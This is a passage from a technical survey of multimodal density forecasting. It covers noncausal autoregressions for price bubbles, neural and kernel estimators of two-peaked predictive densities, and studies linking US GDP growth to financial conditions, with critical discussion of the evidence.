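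Chiu and colleagues tested the forecasts by re-estimating the models each month from 1960 to 2014. They scored the densities with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which integrates the squared gap between the forecast and observed cumulative distributions and is lower for better forecasts. The table shows each model's one-month-ahead score divided by that of a VAR with normal shocks of constant variance, so values below 1 are improvements. The stochastic-volatility model lets the size of the shocks drift gradually instead of switching.

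| Variable and forecast period | Student t shocks | Two-regime shocks | Stochastic volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, 1961–2014 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Industrial production, 1990–2014 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Interest rate, 1961–2014 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Interest rate, 1990–2014 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Inflation, 1961–2014 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Share prices, 1961–2014 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

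The regime-switching shocks helped most with industrial production and the interest rate. The gains over the standard VAR were larger in calm periods than in the volatile 1970s and 1980s. A likely reason is that a model with constant variance estimates that variance partly from the turbulent earlier decades, which makes its later forecasts too wide. Stochastic volatility did about as well without any regimes, which suggests that most of the improvement came from allowing the size of the shocks to change. However, Chiu and colleagues find that the mixtures clearly beat Student t shocks for the interest rate after 2010, when it was close to zero, which they take as a sign that asymmetry matters as well as fat tails.

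## Noncausal autoregressions for price bubbles

The prices of shares, commodities and cryptocurrencies sometimes climb for months and then fall abruptly. A standard autoregression fits such episodes badly because it forecasts a gradual return to the average after any unusually high value. A noncausal autoregression can reproduce these episodes with one linear equation. During a bubble, its one-step density has two peaks even if the forecaster knows every parameter and the exact starting value. The second peak does not depend on an unobserved regime, whereas in a Markov-switching model it does.

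### How a linear equation produces a crash

The simplest version is

X(t) = r X(t+1) + e(t),

where r is between 0 and 1 and the shocks e(t) are independent with heavy tails. Substituting the equation into itself gives X(t) = e(t) + r e(t+1) + r² e(t+2) + ..., so today's value is a weighted sum of current and future shocks.

Suppose r = 0.8 and the shock in period 10 is 100, while all the others are negligible. Then X is 51 in period 7, 64 in period 8, 80 in period 9 and 100 in period 10. In period 11 it falls back to near zero, because the large shock is in the past and no longer enters the sum. Someone watching the series in real time sees it grow by 25 percent per period and then crash. Gouriéroux and Zakoïan (2016), in *Local Explosion Modelling by Noncausal Process*, point out that the model can produce many such explosions while remaining stationary, meaning that its long-run distribution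 does not change over time.

"Noncausal" is a statistical term for this dependence on future shocks and does not mean that later events cause earlier ones. A price can appear to depend on future shocks because it reflects what traders expect. *Causal Non-causal State Space Models and the Modelling of Financial Bubbles* (Krabbe, 2026) shows that a related model can be consistent with a standard theory of share prices under rational expectations.

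The heavy tails are essential because with Gaussian shocks the series would have the same statistical properties in both directions of time, so it would not rise slowly and fall suddenly. *Bubble Detection with Application to Green Bubbles* (2025) notes that with Gaussian shocks it is also impossible to tell a noncausal model from an ordinary one using the data.

### The one-step density

Let g be the density of the shock and f_X the stationary density of X. Tomorrow's value, X(t+1), depends only on shocks from t+1 onwards, so it is independent of e(t). If tomorrow's value is y, today's value can be x only if e(t) = x − ry. The joint density of the two values is therefore g(x − ry) f_X(y), and dividing by the density of today's value gives

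f(y | x) = g(x − ry) f_X(y) / f_X(x).

The first factor is largest at y = x/r, where the bubble keeps growing, and the second at the centre of the stationary distribution, where the bubble has burst. With Gaussian shocks, their product is a single bell curve centred on rx. With heavy tails, neither factor falls fast enough to remove the other's peak.

The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with tails so heavy that it has no mean, gives an exact answer. With unit scale, its density is g(u) = 1/(π(1 + u²)). The scales of independent Cauchy variables add up, so for r = 0.8 the stationary distribution is Cauchy with scale 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 5. The one-step density is then

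f(y | x) = (25 + x²) / (π [1 + (x − 0.8y)²] [25 + y²]).

If x = 0, both factors are centred on zero and the density has one peak. If x = 20, the main peak is at 24.9, where the density is 0.209. Below that, the density falls to 0.007 at 11.5 and then rises to 0.014 at a second peak near 1.1. The second peak is much wider than the first, so the probability of a value below 11.5 is still 0.19.

In the table, a collapse means an outcome below the lowest point between the peaks.

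| Current value x | Peaks of the one-step density | Lowest density between the peaks, as a share of the smaller peak | Probability of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 10 | 12.4 | – | – |
| 15 | 1.6 and 18.7 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 1.1 and 24.9 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.4 and 62.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The second peak appears when x is more than about 11.2 from zero, which happens 27 percent of the time in this model. Only the current value changes from row to row.

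The two peaks correspond to two ways of reaching 20. Either tomorrow's value is about 25 and today's shock is ordinary, or today's shock is itself about 20 and tomorrow's value is ordinary. For a Cauchy variable, the probability of exceeding a large number is proportional to its scale. The scale of 0.8X(t+1) is 4 and the scale of e(t) is 1, so the odds are about 4 to 1 that the bubble continues. With Gaussian shocks, the most likely explanation is a combination of the two, because one extreme value is much less likely than two moderately large ones.

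This is consistent with the earlier result that a known model with additive Gaussian shocks always has a bell-shaped one-step density. The shock e(t) here is non-Gaussian, and it is also part of today's value, so it is not independent of what the forecaster already knows. The same model is nonlinear when it is written forward in time with a shock that is independent of that information.

As in the staircase example, the mean is a poor forecast. At x = 20 the mean is exactly 20, where the density is about an eleventh of its height at the main peak. In general the mean equals the current value, which Gouriéroux and Zakoïan describe as a unit root in the Cauchy case. *Forecast performance and bubble analysis in noncausal MAR(1, 1) processes*, by Gouriéroux, Hencic and Jasiac, also attributes the difficulty of point forecasts during explosive episodes to multimodality.

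The formula also gives the one-step variance, 6.25 + 0.25x², so the standard deviation rises from 2.5 at x = 0 to 10.3 at x = 20. Far from the centre, the predictive density falls with the fourth power of y, whereas the density of the shock falls only with the square, so the forecast has a finite variance even though the shock does not. *Mixed Causal-Noncausal AR Processes and the Modelling of Explosive Bubbles* (2019) shows that forecasts from a broader class of models also have lighter tails than the shocks and a changing variance.

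### How long a bubble lasts

The Cauchy distribution belongs to the family of stable distributions, whose tail index α runs from just above 0 to 2. The Cauchy has α = 1 and the Gaussian has α = 2, and a lower index means heavier tails. For stable shocks with α below 2, the probability that a large bubble is still growing after h periods is approximately

r^(αh),

and the probability that it has collapsed is 1 − r^(αh). With r = 0.9 and α = 1.4, a bubble survives one period with probability 0.86, two periods with probability 0.74 and five periods with probability 0.48.

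*Conditional moments of noncausal alpha-stable processes and the prediction of bubble crash* (Fries, 2018) derives crash odds of this kind for a general class of models. In the simple model above, once a bubble is large, the chance that it bursts next period depends on neither its age nor its height. That is a strong assumption about a real market, where a long rise may make traders more nervous. Every bubble in the simple model also grows at the same rate, 1/r. Fries extends the results to sums of several noncausal processes, which allow bubbles in one series to grow at different rates.

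Researchers have applied these models to series such as inflation, commodity prices and share indices. *Understanding the explosive trend in EU ETS prices* (2019) uses the crash odds to study the price of European carbon permits.

### Several series at once

In *Nonlinear Fore(Back)casting and Innovation Filtering for Causal-Noncausal VAR Models*, Gourieroux and Jasiak extend the one-step density above to mixed VARs, which have both causal and noncausal components. With one lag, the model is Y(t) = ΦY(t−1) + ε(t), where some eigenvalues of the matrix Φ exceed 1 in absolute value. The series can still be stationary because these eigenvalues, which would make an ordinary VAR explode, belong to the noncausal components.

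A change of coordinates separates the noncausal components, Z₂ = A₂Y, from the causal ones. If g is now the density of ε, l₂ the stationary density of Z₂, and J₂ the block of the transformed matrix that contains the large eigenvalues, the density is

f(y | Y(T)) = [l₂(A₂y) / l₂(A₂Y(T))] × |det J₂| × g(y − ΦY(T)).

The ratio has the same role as f_X(y)/f_X(x) in the single-variable formula, which is a special case with Φ = 1/r. Without a noncausal component, the ratio and the determinant disappear and only the shock's density remains.

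Gourieroux and Jasiak applied the formula to 257 daily prices of Bitcoin and Ethereum from July 2021 to April 2022, after removing a smooth trend. The estimated eigenvalues were −0.49 and 1.17, so the two currencies shared one noncausal component, a combination with positive weights on both. The noncausal component captured the spikes and explosive stretches in the prices, while the causal component was much more stable.

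They then forecast the prices on 4 April 2022, which they had left out of the estimation. They used the mode of the density as the forecast, which missed Bitcoin's closing price of 46,623 dollars by 105 dollars and Ethereum's of 3,521 dollars by 22 dollars. Both closing prices fell within their 90 percent intervals. The Bitcoin interval was skewed, extending about three times as far above the forecast as below it. But one day's forecast is little evidence of whether the whole density is right, and the application does not test whether the model gives the correct odds of a crash.

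In their simulations, estimation added to the uncertainty. In an artificial sample of about 200 observations, the estimated 80 percent interval for one variable ran from −7.0 to 0.4. A wider interval, built to contain the true 80 percent interval with probability 0.9, ran from −11.8 to 5.2. In a separate experiment, the 80 percent intervals for the noncausal variable contained 89 to 93 percent of outcomes, so they were too wide on average.

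### Which estimators find both peaks

Calculating the exact density requires the stationary density of the noncausal component, which has no simple formula for most stable distributions. Estimating it from data is hardest in the tails, where observations are scarce and the second peak matters most. Dumitrescu, Peignon and Thomas (2026) proposed a neural network for this problem in *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series*.

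Their mixture density network takes current and past values as inputs and returns the weights, centres, widths, skews and tail thicknesses of a mixture of skewed Student t distributions. The January version has two hidden layers of 64 units and ten mixture components. Training gives extra weight to observations that start from extreme values. This makes the network overstate the probability of extreme outcomes, so a second step recalibrates the density on separate data.

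Dumitrescu and colleagues compared the network with four other estimators:

- the Nadaraya-Watson method, which smooths the outcomes that followed similar starting values;
- a method of Lanne, Luoto and Saikkonen, which simulates future shocks;
- the Gourieroux-Jasiak formula with estimated inputs;
- FlexZBoost, a general machine-learning method for densities.

They trained the network on 5,000 simulated observations from several noncausal models. For the simple model with r = 0.9 and α = 1.4, they plotted one-step-ahead densities starting from the 1st percentile, the centre and the 99th percentile of the series. In theory, a bubble at either extreme continues with probability 0.86 and collapses with probability 0.14. By visual inspection, only the network recovered both peaks cleanly. The first three alternatives gave irregular densities with gaps and spikes, and FlexZBoost added small spurious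 bumps.

A later revision shows the alternatives' shortcomings more clearly two steps ahead, when the collapse probability is 0.26. The Lanne method and the Gourieroux-Jasiak estimator largely missed the collapse because they concentrated probability in narrow peaks near the current value. FlexZBoost also failed to show the collapse as a distinct outcome. Nadaraya-Watson found a second feature in the left tail, but did not do so consistently in both tails.

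The Cauchy case allows a stricter test because the true density is known. The table gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true one-step density to each estimate, averaged over starting values. Lower values are better. "Centre" covers starting values between the 10th and 90th percentiles, and "tails" covers those between the 1st and 10th and between the 90th and 99th.

| Estimator | Centre, January | Tails, January | Centre, revision | Tails, revision |
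|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture density network | 0.93 | 1.22 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| FlexZBoost | 2.88 | 3.41 | 2.08 | 2.97 |
| Gourieroux-Jasiak | 2.51 | 8.39 | 0.13 | 12.41 |
| Nadaraya-Watson | 0.58 | 11.45 | 0.56 | 3.96 |
| Lanne and colleagues | 2.34 | 13.10 | 0.21 | 18.86 |

The network was best in the tails both times, though not in the centre. The other rankings depend heavily on the design. In the revision, Dumitrescu and colleagues estimated the model from only 300 observations, trained the network on 2,000 values simulated from the estimated model, and recalibrated every method, not just their own. The Gourieroux-Jasiak estimator rose from fourth to first in the centre but did worse in the tails. Its formula is exact, so the tail errors must come from the estimated inputs and the numerical approximations.

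The network was also faster in the January study, producing 5,000 one-step densities in under three minutes, compared with about an hour for the Gourieroux-Jasiak estimator.

### Can a few episodes identify the model?

The main objection to these forecasts is that a handful of episodes must identify both the noncausal form and the tail index, and the predicted probability of a crash depends directly on them. Causal and noncausal autoregressions are indistinguishable in Gaussian data, so the evidence comes from departures from normality, and in a price series the largest of these are a few booms and crashes.

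Dumitrescu and colleagues estimated the model on monthly US natural gas prices from January 1976 to January 1997, about 250 observations. In the January version of the paper, they selected a purely noncausal model with r = 0.957 and α = 1.78. In the revision, they selected a mixed model for the same period and estimated α as 1.16 by maximum likelihood, but as 1.64 by a method that does not specify the distribution of the shocks. If r is 0.957, a large bubble has a 46 percent chance of collapsing within a year when α is 1.16 and a 58 percent chance when α is 1.64.

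The form of the model matters even more. The mixed model's two coefficients are 0.977 and 0.242. With α = 1.16, a bubble survives another month with probability 0.97 if 0.977 is the noncausal coefficient, and 0.19 if 0.242 is. The revision's text describes strong noncausal persistence, but its table lists 0.977 under the symbol that the paper defines as the causal coefficient.

The two peaks also depend on the number of noncausal lags, which the data may not determine. A model with one noncausal root gives two possible outcomes during an extreme episode. The January version cites a proof that, with two or more noncausal roots, the forecast instead converges to a single point once the forecaster uses the recent path as well as the current value, so the date of the crash is in principle predictable.

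Dumitrescu and colleagues offer a partial reply. They prefer maximum likelihood because the theory behind the other method requires finite fourth moments, which stable shocks do not have. Their estimates are broadly similar when they extend the sample to 2024. Their simulations include the error from estimating the parameters on 300 observations, but they draw the data from the same family of models that the forecaster assumes, so they cannot show that gas prices belong to that family.

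The revision provides a more direct test by comparing the network's forecasts of actual prices from 1997 to 2024 with those of an ordinary Gaussian autoregression, using seven scores. One month ahead, the Gaussian model was better on five of them, including the CRPS. The network was better on the log score, which is the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome, and on a version of it that focuses on high prices. At every horizon from three months onwards, the network was better on at least six of the seven scores. These results support the combination of noncausal dynamics and heavy tails at longer horizons, but they do not show how much each contributes. A comparison with a causal autoregression that has equally heavy-tailed shocks would be a better test of whether the noncausal part helps.

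Hecq and Voisin (2019), in *Forecasting bubbles with mixed causal-noncausal autoregressive models*, suggest computing one-step densities in two ways, once with simulations from the assumed model and once with the sample itself, and illustrate this with nickel prices. Comparing the two helps show how much of a crash probability comes from the assumed model and how much from the past behaviour of the series.

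## US growth and financial conditions estimated without a fixed functional form

Threshold, regime-switching and noncausal models fix the form of the dynamics before estimation. A forecaster can avoid that choice by finding past quarters that resembled the current one and looking at what followed them. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2021) did this for US GDP growth and the NFCI in *Multimodality in Macrofinancial Dynamics*. In their estimates, next quarter's joint density is close to Gaussian in normal times but has several peaks when financial conditions are tight.

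The study uses quarterly data from 1973Q1 to 2019Q1, with the weekly NFCI averaged within each quarter. The NFCI combines 105 measures of money, debt and equity markets and of the banking system. The same economists had already found, in "Vulnerable Growth", that the lower tail of growth moves with financial conditions. Here they examine the whole joint density of growth and financial conditions.

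### A weighted average of what happened next

The method is a kernel estimator, which they set out in a working paper, *Multimodality in Macro-Financial Dynamics* (2019). Measure both variables in standard deviations from their averages. Let x be this quarter's growth g and index f, and let y be next quarter's pair. For each past quarter t, let g(t) and f(t) be growth and the index in that quarter, and y(t) the pair that followed. The estimated density is

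p(y | x) = Σ w(t) N(y(t), b²I),

where the sum runs over past quarters, I is the identity matrix and b is the bandwidth. The weight w(t) is K(t) divided by the sum of K over all past quarters, with

K(t) = exp(−[(g − g(t))² + (f − f(t))²] / (2b²)).

Each past quarter therefore contributes a normal density centred on the outcome in the following quarter, and the quarters most similar to the current one get the most weight. The sample has 184 pairs of a quarter and the one after it, so the one-step density is a mixture of 184 normals. Each component corresponds to a past quarter, rather than to a possible parameter value as it would if a forecaster averaged over posterior draws.

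Adrian and colleagues chose b ≈ 0.5, or half a standard deviation. A past quarter with the same growth and index as today then has K = 1. If its index was one standard deviation away from today's, K is 0.14, and at two standard deviations K is 0.0003. So when conditions are very tight, the many ordinary quarters in the sample get almost no weight.

Unlike a regression line, the estimator does not extrapolate. Its components are all centered on past outcomes, so the density cannot have a peak outside their range. For longer horizons, Adrian and colleagues simulate many paths, using each simulated quarter as the next starting point.

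### The choice of bandwidth

The bandwidth b largely determines how many peaks the density can have. Under the rule for two equal bell curves, two past outcomes can form separate peaks only if they lie more than 2b apart. That distance is one standard deviation of the variable when b = 0.5 and two standard deviations when b = 1.

Adrian and colleagues tried a range of bandwidths and kept the one with the best log score in out-of-sample forecasts. They applied the same multiple of the standard deviation to both variables, and to starting values as well as outcomes. Their choice agrees with a textbook rule, which sets the bandwidth to

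1.06 × T^(−1/(4 + M + N))

standard deviations, where T is the number of observations, M the number of conditioning variables and N the number of variables to forecast. With T = 184 and M = N = 2, this gives 0.55.

Because the exponent is −1/8, halving the bandwidth would take 256 times as much data. Adding a second lag of both variables would change the exponent to −1/10, and halving the bandwidth would then require 1,024 times as much. In slides from May 2019, Adrian and colleagues say the method's main drawback is that its estimates quickly become less accurate as variables are added.

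A single bandwidth for the whole sample is also a compromise between what suits calm quarters and what suits crises. Most quarters are calm, so the average log score mainly reflects how well the bandwidth works where data are plentiful. The effective number of past quarters behind a forecast is 1/Σw(t)², which equals n when n quarters share the weight equally. If growth and the index were independent normal variables, this number would be roughly 66 with both at their averages, 16 with the index two standard deviations above average, and 3 with the index three above. The NFCI reaches extreme values more often than a normal variable does, so the true numbers in crises are probably somewhat higher, but the decline is still steep.

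### The episodes with extra peaks

In most quarters, the estimated joint density is a nearly symmetric hill. One quarter ahead, Adrian and colleagues found extra peaks in four episodes, all with unusually tight financial conditions:

- the early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker raised interest rates sharply to bring down inflation;
- 1987, around the stock market crash;
- 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to collapse;
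- the financial crisis, from late 2007.

The effect lasted longer when the tightening was more severe. Forecasts made in the Volcker episode were clearly non-Gaussian up to four quarters ahead, and those made in the financial crisis up to three. After the 1987 crash and the 1998 crisis, the density returned to normal within two quarters.

The forecast made in 2008Q3 for the following quarter has two peaks, one at near-zero growth and average financial conditions, and another, which has more of the probability, at lower growth and tighter conditions. The higher-growth peak almost disappears in the forecasts made in 2008Q4 and 2009Q1. It returns in 2009Q2, and by 2009Q3 the density has a single peak again.

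These estimates use the full sample, so for the forecast made in 2008Q3, the sum in the formula includes 2008Q3 paired with what happened in 2008Q4. This pair gets the largest weight because it matches the starting conditions exactly, and it puts a component of the density right on the outcome being forecast. Some of the probability at the bad peak therefore comes from the crash itself, which was not yet known in 2008Q3.

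The extra peaks depend on including financial conditions. Adrian and colleagues report that a model of growth alone does not produce them, even without a fixed functional form. The choice of index matters much less, as the pattern remained when they replaced GDP growth with the Chicago Fed's National Activity Index, which summarises 85 monthly indicators, and when they replaced the NFCI with the European Central Bank's index of systemic stress for the United States. Both checks change how the economy is measured, but they use the same few crises.

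### Nine starting points

To separate the roles of growth and financial conditions, Adrian and colleagues forecast up to eight quarters ahead from nine starting points, one for each combination of the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of growth and the NFCI.

Tight financial conditions gave the predictive density several peaks even when current growth was very strong, and in that case the density could still have more than one peak two years ahead. Weak growth without tight conditions made the density non-Gaussian but left it with one peak, and this distortion disappeared at horizons beyond two quarters.

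When financial conditions are very tight and growth is very weak, the density for the next quarter has only one peak, at the bad outcome, and extra peaks appear from two quarters ahead. The forecast for next quarter is therefore less divided than when conditions are tight and growth is moderate. The same thing happens in a two-regime model once a recession is obvious. A forecaster who treated multiple peaks in the next-quarter density as a warning signal would get no warning when financial conditions and growth are at their worst.

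Some cells of the grid are based on very little data. About nine quarters fall in the top 5 percent for growth, and about nine in the top 5 percent for the NFCI. If the two variables were unrelated, we would expect only about 0.5 quarters to fall in both groups, and their negative correlation makes the expected number even lower. The forecast for strong growth with tight conditions therefore relies heavily on quarters that were less extreme in growth, the NFCI, or both.

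The grid also includes cumulative growth, which determines the level of GDP. The density for cumulative growth can have several peaks at a horizon where the density for quarterly growth looks almost Gaussian. Most simulated paths have left the bad state by then, but those that spent several quarters there have lost more output than those that spent one.

### How two quarters can make a peak

A hypothetical example shows how much a few crisis quarters can affect a forecast. Suppose the index is now 2 standard deviations above its average, and the forecaster matches past quarters on the index alone. The past data contain five quarters with tight conditions and 150 ordinary ones. All values are in standard deviations from the average, and the bandwidth is 0.5.

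| Past quarter | Index at the time | Growth one quarter later | Weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.26 |
| B | 2.2 | −1.6 | 0.24 |
| C | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| E | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 150 ordinary quarters together | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The forecast density for growth has one peak at −1.8 and another at 0.3. Between them it falls to less than a third of the height of either. The peak at −1.8 comes entirely from quarters A and B. If the forecaster drops A, that peak moves to −1.6 and its weight falls to 0.32. If the forecaster drops both quarters, the density has a single peak at 0.3.

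The result is just as sensitive to the bandwidth. If the forecaster doubles it to one standard deviation, the 150 ordinary quarters receive 81 percent of the weight, and the density has only one peak, near zero.

A second peak of this kind can also arise by chance. Suppose that growth after a tight quarter really follows a single bell curve with the variable's usual standard deviation, and that the estimate splits its weight equally between two past quarters. The estimated density has two peaks whenever the outcomes of those quarters differ by more than one standard deviation, which has probability 0.48. For a joint density of two independent variables, the probability of two peaks is 0.78. Chance peaks become rare when the weight is spread over dozens of quarters, because their outcomes fill the gaps. Chance peaks are therefore most likely in the conditions where Adrian and colleagues found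 extra peaks.

To check for this, one could simulate many samples from a linear VAR with Gaussian shocks, apply the kernel estimator to each, and count how often extra peaks appear when the simulated index is high. Formal tests for the number of peaks similarly compare an estimate with a single-peaked benchmark.

Adrian and colleagues also trace the peaks to past episodes. They write that the estimator needs earlier observations of both kinds of outcome to produce two peaks. Both occurred in the 1970s, when some tightenings led to still tighter conditions and a sharp downturn, while others reversed with only mild damage. They see these episodes as evidence of how the economy responds to financial stress. The episodes could also be a few recessions with different causes that happened to follow similar readings of the index.

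### Forecasts made without later data

An out-of-sample forecast avoids using a crisis quarter's own data to estimate the density that predicts it. Adrian and colleagues re-estimated the density each quarter with the data up to that date, starting from a sample that ended in 1982Q3. They used revised figures throughout, because there is no long history of the NFCI as first published.

The percentiles of growth and of the index were almost the same as in the full-sample estimates, but the shape of the densities changed during the Great Recession. In the paper's comparison for that period, which it describes as one year ahead, the extra peaks were milder and emerged one quarter later. The forecasts also missed how tight financial conditions would become, because a kernel density can only place its components on outcomes already in the sample.

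Wang, Oka and Zhu (2023), in *Distributional Vector Autoregression*, repeated the analysis on the same variables and years with a different estimator. For each possible value of the index, they fitted a regression for the probability that next quarter's index would be at or below that value. They did the same for growth, given the index. Combining the fitted probabilities gives a complete joint distribution, and the method can handle more lags than kernel estimation.

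Their forecasts made in 2008Q3 had a single peak at every horizon up to a year. Two peaks appeared one quarter ahead only after they added the data for 2008Q4. Both were at growth of about −2 percent, but financial conditions were tighter at one, with the NFCI near 2 rather than 1. Wang and colleagues conclude that their results confirm the main findings of Adrian and colleagues, and both studies do find that extra peaks accompany tight conditions. But the details differ in ways that matter to a forecaster, since the 2008Q3 forecasts showed no sign of a second peak and neither peak a quarter later was a good outcome.

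Gaps in the data can also separate peaks in this method. When the cut-off moves between two neighbouring observed values of the index, every quarter stays on the same side of it, so the fitted probability doesn't change. A range of the index with no observations therefore gets no probability until the forecaster smooths the result. Wang and colleagues used a bandwidth of 0.25 for the index, which is narrow compared with the distance of about 1 between their two peaks.

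Wang and colleagues also note that the extra peaks come mainly from the NFCI, which helps reconcile the joint densities with more sceptical work on growth alone. In *When Is Growth at Risk?* (2020), Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues concluded that the data determine little about the distribution of GDP growth except its mean, and that financial variables add little information about its shape beyond what real indicators provide. The regime-switching estimates of Caldara and colleagues likewise supported a long lower tail for growth more strongly than two separate outcomes.

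### Against two linear VARs

Adrian and colleagues compared their out-of-sample forecasts with those of two linear VARs with one lag. The first has Gaussian errors. In the second, the error distribution can have any shape and is also estimated with a kernel method.

In good times, the kernel model had the best log scores at horizons of one, two, four and eight quarters, and the VAR with free errors came second. During the financial crisis, the kernel model did worse than both VARs one quarter ahead but better at longer horizons. Its gains one quarter ahead therefore came when its density had one peak, not during the period when the extra peaks appeared.

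Adrian and colleagues attribute the losses to outliers. A few extreme quarters strongly influence the fit of a linear VAR, so it fits the crisis fairly well, whereas the kernel model treated the crisis as exceptional and gave it a low probability. Because the kernel model's components are narrow, such a miss sharply lowers the log density. If an outcome lies one standard deviation beyond every relevant past outcome, its log density under even the nearest component is 2 points below that component's peak, and at two standard deviations it is 8 points below.

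They also checked calibration with the probability integral transform (PIT), the forecast's cumulative probability at the value that occurred. If forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For growth and for the index, one quarter and one year ahead, the kernel model's PITs stayed well within the 5 percent test bands and were generally closer to uniform than those of the two VARs. The bands are only approximate, because the theory behind them assumes an estimation sample of constant length. The test also pools all quarters and treats each variable separately, so it has little power to detect a joint density with the wrong shape in a few crisis quarters.

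The VAR with free errors produced a single peak throughout the Great Recession. Adrian and colleagues infer that the extra peaks come from the nonlinear transmission of shocks rather than from non-Gaussian shocks. This inference rules out only non-Gaussian shocks whose distribution never changes. In a VAR with such shocks, current conditions can move the density but not change its shape. If the errors have one peak on average, the forecast has one peak in every quarter, even during a crisis.

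The comparison leaves other explanations open. The distribution of the shocks could change with financial conditions, as it does in models where volatility differs between regimes. Or the true density could have only one peak even in a crisis, and the extra peaks in the estimate could come from the small number of comparable quarters. The kernel model is much more exposed to that problem than the linear VAR, which estimates a single error distribution from all quarters.

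### Changing one part of the forecast

An impulse response traces the effect of a shock over time. In a linear VAR with constant error variance, a shock moves the centre of every later forecast density and leaves the shape alone. Adrian and colleagues use a density impulse response, which compares two complete densities at each horizon. For a change in financial conditions, they factor next quarter's joint density into the density of growth and the density of the index given growth,

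p(g, f | x) = p(g | x) × p(f | g, x),

and replace only the second factor. They then simulate later quarters from the unchanged model. The response at each horizon is the new density minus the original one, and it depends on where the economy starts.

They applied this to the forecast made in 2008Q3. In the first experiment, they moved probability from the tightest financial conditions in 2008Q4 towards the middle of the distribution, without changing the density of growth in that quarter. Two peaks remained in 2008Q4, though the bad one was milder. By 2009Q1 only the good peak was left, and the bad tails were thinner for the rest of 2009.

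The second experiment removed the worst outcomes for growth and kept the density of financial conditions fixed. Several peaks remained at every horizon. The extremes of the index became slightly more likely in 2009Q1, and after that the densities were almost the same as without the change.

Wang and colleagues ran similar experiments on out-of-sample forecasts. When they replaced the distribution of the NFCI in 2008Q4 with a narrow one around zero, mean forecast growth rose by about 0.9 percentage points in each of the next two quarters and by 0.2 points in 2009Q4. When they instead ruled out negative growth in 2008Q4, mean forecast growth rose by 1.8 points in that quarter but only 0.2 points in the next, and the NFCI forecast barely changed.

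Both studies present these results as possible effects of policy, which assumes that calmer markets cause the growth outcomes that follow them. The simulations show only what usually followed quarters with calmer markets, and markets are often calm because the outlook is good. A policy that lowered the index without improving the outlook might do less for growth than these figures suggest.

### Why tight conditions could split the outlook

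Adrian and colleagues draw on two families of economic theory. In the first, banks and other financial intermediaries face limits that constrain them only in bad times. Suppose a bank may hold assets worth at most ten times its capital. With capital of 10 and assets of 80, it can lose 2 and keep its remaining 78, because capital of 8 supports assets of 80. If it starts with assets of 100, the same loss leaves it with 98, and it has to sell 18 to meet the limit. If many banks sell at once, prices fall and cause further losses. A shock of a given size therefore does little damage when banks are well below the limit but a lot when they are close to it.

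Boyarchenko, Adrian and Giannone (2020), in a draft of the same study, describe several models of this kind. In He and Krishnamurthy's model, the limit applies to the capital intermediaries can raise, and the return investors demand for bearing risk jumps when the limit binds. In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, the economy occasionally enters volatile crises even when outside shocks are small. Other models limit the losses an intermediary may risk, so the mean and volatility of growth move together.

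These models have Gaussian shocks and run in continuous time or in short steps, which offers a structural reason for a non-Gaussian forecast one quarter ahead. A quarter in the data covers many steps in the model, and each shock passes through the nonlinear response before the next one arrives. A known model with additive Gaussian shocks gives a Gaussian density one step ahead, but that result does not apply to the quarterly density because a quarter is more than one step.

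The second family of models has multiple equilibria, which means that the same economic fundamentals are consistent with more than one outcome. The classic example is Diamond and Dybvig's model of bank runs, in which it makes sense for depositors to leave their money in the bank if they expect others to do so, and to withdraw it if they expect a run. Gertler, Kiyotaki and Prestipino put such runs into a model of the whole economy, where runs become more likely as banks' balance sheets weaken. Such a model produces a second peak in the predictive density in bad times and almost none in good times.

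We cannot tell from a two-peaked density which family of models is right. Suppose that growth follows N(2, 1) without a bank run and N(−4, 1) with one, and that depositors run with probability 0.3. The forecast density is 0.7 N(2, 1) + 0.3 N(−4, 1). Suppose instead that runs never happen, but growth follows N(−4, 1) whenever losses within the quarter push banks past their capital limit, an event that also has probability 0.3. The density is the same, although each set of fundamentals now leads to only one outcome. The difference matters for policy because a credible deposit guarantee can prevent a run just by changing what depositors expect, whereas banks that have reached their capital limit need more capital or a looser limit.

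Adrian and colleagues later became more cautious about this. In their May 2019 slides, they raise nonlinearity as an alternative explanation but conclude that economic theory has to consider models with multiple equilibria in bad times. In later versions, they state that several peaks are not, on their own, evidence of multiple equilibria, and they cite work by Morris and Shin, whose models have strong amplification but a single equilibrium because people have imperfect information.

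They also conjecture that the US economy has always returned to the good peak since 1973 because of aggressive government action, and that bad policy let it settle at the bad one in 1929–33. Their sample begins four decades after the Depression, so they cannot use it to test this.

### A second method on much the same history

*Generative Regression with IQ-BART* aimed partly to check whether the extra peaks would still appear under a different method. IQ-BART estimates the quantiles of next quarter's value, and the estimator itself needs no kernel bandwidth. It assigns each observation one or more random probability levels between 0 and 1, and a sum of trees models how the quantile varies with that level, current growth and the current index. Drawing a new probability level and reading off the quantile gives a simulated outcome.

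To measure how pronounced the peaks in its NFCI forecasts were, the study used Silverman's critical bandwidth, the smallest amount of kernel smoothing that leaves a density with one peak.

The peaks it found for 2008 make it less likely that those of Adrian and colleagues are an artifact of the kernel formula. However, the data run from 1973Q1 to 2024Q2, so about nine tenths of the quarters are ones that Adrian and colleagues used, including all four of their episodes. If those crises are unrepresentative, a new estimator cannot correct for that. The estimates for 2008 also use the full sample, so the data used to forecast the crisis quarters again included those quarters.

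The study also tested out-of-sample forecasts of GDP growth, estimating each model on 157 quarters and scoring it on the last 50, which begin in 2012Q1. The table gives the average CRPS and the average interval score for an 80 percent interval. The interval score is the width of the interval plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower values are better for both.

| Method | CRPS | Interval score |
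|---|---|---|
| IQ-BART | 2.95 | 38.54 |
| Additive model for location, scale and shape | 2.99 | 42.57 |
| BART with constant error variance | 3.03 | 40.81 |
| Linear autoregression with one lag | 3.06 | 38.82 |
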